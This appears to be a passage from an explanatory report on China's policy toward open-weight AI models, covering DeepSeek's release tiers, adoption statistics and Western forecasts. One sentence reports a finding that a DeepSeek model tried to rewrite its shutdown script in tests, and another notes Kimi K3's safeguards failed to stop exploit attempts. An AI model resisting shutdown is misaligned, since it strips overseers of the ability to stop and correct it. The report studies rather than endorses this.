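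Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that the new catalogue would not impede international exchange. The two lawyers said the companies were now asking for clearer instructions on how to comply.

The comment period ended on 15 November. There were no reports of a final catalogue by early December 2026, so the thresholds and automatic licences were still proposals. The registration requirement was already binding and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

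### DeepSeek's own rules

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page policy on when it would release its weights. The company reaffirmed its commitment to open-weight models. However, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), also on ChinaTechNews, reports that a model the company approves for its app and API will now need a second approval before anyone can download it. DeepSeek had tended to make the two decisions together.

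DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It rates a model L1 in an area if the model is weaker than the best open one, and can release it under standard procedures. A model that equals or beats the best open one is rated L2 and needs measures to reduce the risk, tests without the safety filters that protect DeepSeek's own website, and the consent of an ethics committee with at least seven members. The company must also consider releasing it in stages. A model that matches the leading closed ones in any area is rated L3, and DeepSeek will publish it only if an analysis shows a safety margin below the most dangerous thresholds.

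The tests without filters matter because people who download the weights don't get the filters, which stay on DeepSeek's servers. About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12 percent with them.

The policy is DeepSeek's own. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* does not mention any government order behind it, although DeepSeek took some of its danger categories from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The company's tests also differ from the ministries'. A model with 3 trillion parameters could be rated L1 in every area and still need an export licence, while a small model with unusually strong biology capabilities could fall below the ministries' thresholds and fail DeepSeek's review.

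DeepSeek left itself considerable freedom. It relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and does not promise to publish its full safety analyses. Its lower threshold also depends on competitors' models, so a DeepSeek model classed as L2 may become L1 as soon as Alibaba or Moonshot publishes a stronger one.

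## How Western observers measured and read the shift

Nobody knows how many people use DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models, because anyone can copy the weights and run them without telling the developer. Researchers outside China have therefore counted signs of use on public websites and in published papers. Nearly all of these counts show that Chinese models spread quickly, but they are much less useful for judging the Chinese government's role.

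### Downloads and derivatives

Most of the figures come from Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of its downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and US developers for 15.8 percent. The lead is narrow, and the two countries together made up only a third of downloads. Up to Speed's *China's open-source bet* traces the numbers to a study by MIT and Hugging Face.

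Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A student who deletes a model after an hour counts as much as a bank that runs it for a year, and a cloud company may serve a million customers from one download.

Making a derivative model takes more commitment than downloading one, since someone has to train or modify the original. In September 2025, 63 percent of new derivatives on Hugging Face started from a Chinese model, though their makers could have been anywhere. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, found that derivatives of Chinese models had outnumbered those of American ones since February 2025. Alibaba's models alone had more derivatives than those of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined. Many derivatives probably have no users except their makers.

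The Chinese lead in derivatives began within weeks of R1's release and half a year before the AI+ Opinions, so the Opinions can't have caused it. The quality of the models is a more likely cause. In December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers and vote. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game such rankings, but gaming seems unlikely to explain all 22 results.

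### Models in scientific papers

Scientists usually name the models they use, which makes their papers a better record of use than downloads. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles for model names, then trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model in their research from those that only mentioned one. It also removed papers that only disclosed a chatbot's help with writing or similar chores, leaving 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

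Papers that used only one family of models are the most telling, because the researchers had to choose. In the first half of 2026, 44.0 percent of these papers used an open-weight family. Qwen accounted for 22.0 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for Llama and 3.0 percent for DeepSeek. The share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9 percent in 2023 to 44.2 percent.

Authors at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model, after adjustment for date and research field, but they favoured Chinese open-weight models rather than open models in general. In 2026, the adjusted share choosing a Chinese open-weight model was 37.1 percent for papers from Chinese institutions and 9.2 percent for papers with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the shares were 15.0 and 18.5 percent. Dunivin concludes that scientists were moving between groups of products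 more than they were turning to open science.

Beijing's promotion at home could explain this pattern, but so could Qwen's low price, strong Chinese and easy availability in China. Dunivin cannot separate these causes. He could also identify a first or last author's country for only 39.5 percent of the 2026 papers that relied on Qwen. In the papers with enough data for this analysis, the open-weight share for 2026 is 35.8 percent instead of 44.0 percent.

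### Forks and American export controls

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards open models. It counts forks on GitHub, which are copies of a project that developers make in their own accounts, usually to change it or build on it.

The researchers chose four events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For each event, they compared the number of forks, or copies of a project, in the surrounding weeks with the number in the week just before it. Among developers they associate with China, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, or about one extra fork a week for every seven projects. The rise among developers they associate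 with the United States was 0.012, or about one for every 83 projects.

The weak point is the method for locating developers by time of day, which assigned every fork before 18:00 to China and every later one to the United States. If those times are in UTC, as GitHub's records normally are, the "Chinese" group includes forks made during the whole European working day and the morning in New York.

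The timing is another problem, because the week before the controls of 7 October 2022 was China's National Day holiday, when programmers do less work. Some rise afterwards was likely whatever Washington did. Jin and colleagues also compare language-model projects with other software, which would remove the holiday effect if the holiday slowed both equally, but not the effect of a popular new model released in the same weeks.

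Jin and colleagues write only that US policy is "associated" with the shift. Their result is consistent with developers turning to technology that Washington could not cut off their access to, but it does not show that the controls caused this. All four events happened before R1, so the study can't test the effect of Beijing's explicit promotion of open models in 2025.

They also found that American patents almost never mention Chinese models, although papers by researchers at American companies regularly do. They suspect that lawyers discourage companies from naming Chinese models. Part of the reason may be that the US patent office usually publishes applications 18 months after filing.

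### Strategy or bottom-up movement

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) makes the fullest case that openness is a deliberate national strategy. The argument starts from China's shortage of computing power. In 2025 the four biggest American tech firms put $350 billion or more into AI, and the comparable Chinese firms put in less than $40 billion. If a Chinese company publishes its weights, programmers around the world improve the model at their own expense. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their hardware to a model they can inspect, which weakens Nvidia's hold on developers.

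The other half of Cheung and Wang's argument is about foreign influence. They quote Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai.

This is good evidence that openness suits Beijing, but weaker evidence that Beijing planned it. Zhang is an academic, and the AI+ Opinions do not connect open source with chips. Cheung and Wang acknowledge that the companies also had their own reasons for openness. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said the company's flagship model was closed in 2024 and that R1's success changed the management's mind. He added that Americans would not trust a Chinese company's API, so Z.ai had to open its model to enter the US market.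 ByteDance, meanwhile, kept its Doubao models closed.

American chip controls could have encouraged openness without any plan from Beijing. Webster points out that a start-up with few chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model for users.

Kevin Xu, who writes Interconnected, argues that "the bureaucrats followed the code and the community". His best evidence is that companies and volunteers acted before the government did. From 2008 to 2013, Alibaba replaced IBM, Oracle and EMC products with commodity servers and open-source software because its bills were growing too fast. Volunteers founded Kaiyuanshe, the "Open Source Society", in 2014 and taught Chinese programmers how to run public projects. Xu also sees a commercial motive today, because growth at home is slow and foreign customers who distrust Chinese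 companies can try an open model for free.

Xu took part in much of this history at GitHub and the Chinese database company PingCAP, so he knows it well and is fond of it. He explains the habits of Chinese programmers better than he explains why anyone would give away a model that was very expensive to train. He also plays down the state's help. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that help substantial, although it did not oblige anyone to publish weights.

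### Cycle or unresolved balance

Singer and Sheehan, writing in July 2025, saw the embrace of DeepSeek as one phase in a cycle in which China's leaders loosen control when they feel behind in technology and tighten it when they feel strong. From 2020 to 2022, when leaders felt confident, officials stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. Then ChatGPT appeared, economic growth fell to 3.1 percent in 2022, and regulators softened their chatbot rules.

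R1 restored confidence, and Singer and Sheehan saw early signs that government control was returning. They cited reported travel limits on DeepSeek's staff and an instruction to headhunters to stop recruiting from the company. But the economy was still weak, and venture investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025. For the first time since 2017, confidence favored tighter control while the economy favored looser control. Singer and Sheehan therefore did not predict which would have more influence on policy.

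That caution was sensible, though it makes the theory hard to test, since either more control or less would fit it. The record since then is mixed. A month after they wrote, the State Council promoted open models in the AI+ Opinions. Fifteen months after, the commerce ministry proposed export controls, with an automatic licence for open releases. The restrictions on DeepSeek's staff fit the cycle better than that licence does.

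Graham Webster, writing in August 2026, thinks the government has not decided how to balance development and security. His best evidence is that officials allowed the releases of DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. They could have stopped these releases, so they evidently did not consider them an unacceptable risk.

He then asks what might change their minds. He thinks dissidents using open models are unlikely to do so, because the state watches online life closely and the best models can require millions of dollars of hardware. He worries more about cyberattacks. An analysis by the US and UK governments rated the offensive cyber skills of leading Chinese models well below those of the best American ones, but found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. A demonstration that a model could help make a pathogen might also alarm the leadership.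 Even then, officials could require safer training instead of banning releases.

Webster adds that Chinese officials may feel they have time. The usual Silicon Valley estimate is that the best open Chinese models trail the leading American models by roughly six months, so a new danger should appear in the United States first.

The weakness of his reading is that an "unresolved tension" is compatible with almost any later policy. Still, it describes the October proposal well. The proposal would require a licence for large open releases but grant it automatically, and officials who had settled on either openness or control would be unlikely to choose that combination.

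### Washington's response

American officials treated the spread of Chinese models mainly as a competitive problem. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported in March 2026 that Chinese laboratories had made seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in November and December 2025. According to *Is China's Open-Source AI Strategy Sustainable Amid Pressure?* (2026), the commission also cited estimates that about 80 percent of American AI start-ups used Chinese open models, though "use" can mean anything from a brief trial to a finished product. The commission's vice chairman, Michael Kuiken, warned that China's advantage could grow as AI moves into robots and other machines.

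The United States responded in part by promoting open models to compete with China's. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration encouraged American developers to release such models because it thought they could become global standards in business and research. The Department of Energy later launched a programme for open scientific models.

The other response was to restrict Chinese models. In late July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, American officials gave what *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) called a strong, coordinated signal that they would act against Chinese AI companies. According to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, the administration was considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List, the trade blacklist that already included Huawei, and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury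 Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad limits on open models. Nvidia, at least, has a commercial interest in open models because it sells chips to the people who run them. Beijing was discussing its own limits on foreign access the same month, so both governments were considering restrictions on some of the same models.

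### Forecasts of closure

Almost as soon as R1 came out, people began predicting that Beijing would end open releases. *DeepSeek*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, compares powerful open models with guns. It argues that China does not let civilians buy guns and would not tolerate a downloadable model that let one person black out a city.

Others expected financial pressure to end open releases. In April 2026 ChinaTalk noted that some Chinese laboratories were keeping their newest weights private, and concluded that they could not afford to train expensive models and give them away. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* repeats that argument and adds some evidence. Technicians at Moonshot said in May that their research team favoured openness, while the marketing team wanted the revenue from closed models. Reuters' commentary service, Breakingviews,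 had also pointed to forces that could erode China's commitment to openness. Thorbecke (2026), a Bloomberg column published in April, took the opposite view in its title, *Why China Can’t Quit ‘Open’ AI*.

The predictions multiplied in July 2026, when Reuters reported the access talks and wrote of a possible "silicon curtain" around Chinese AI. By some estimates, a Chinese laboratory was four months from matching Anthropic's Mythos. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed a model as capable as Kimi K3 to be open. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, a day early.

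| Date | Forecast | Expected trigger | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Singer and Sheehan: tighter control is possible | Confidence in Chinese AI, above all if the economy recovers | Export controls proposed; open releases continued |
| December 2025 | Meinhardt and colleagues: sudden limits are possible, but not imminent | A serious AI accident or security threat | No ban |
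| April 2026 | ChinaTalk: companies will stop giving away their best models | Training costs | Alibaba closed some top models, then reopened the line |
| July 2026 | Reuters: a "silicon curtain" may rise | Officials treating the best models as national assets | Controls proposed, but online access left free |
| July 2026 | The Strategist: a mix of open and closed | A model of unprecedented power | The mix continued; DeepSeek adopted its own release tests |
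| August 2026 | Cheung and Wang: free release for basic models, review for frontier ones, domestic use only for the most sensitive | Security risks | Tiers proposed, with an automatic licence for large open releases |

The forecast based on cost came closest to being right. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API and kept Qwen 3.7 closed, probably for business reasons, since it has a large cloud service to sell. On 19 July, two days after Xi's speech in Shanghai, it said Qwen 3.8 would be open. The Strategist attributes this decision to the speech, which is plausible, but the evidence is mostly the timing. Alibaba also followed Moonshot in asking outside companies that host its models for a share of their revenue, so it can publish the weights and still charge for some of their use.

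Chinese companies kept publishing models after the October proposal. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download that month. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) says that both companies reportedly registered open releases of their own, but that neither immediately answered Reuters' questions about it.

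Forecasters who expected Beijing to end all open model releases have been wrong so far. Others predicted that a disaster, or a model as dangerous as a weapon, would lead to a ban, and almost two years of open releases do little to refute that prediction.
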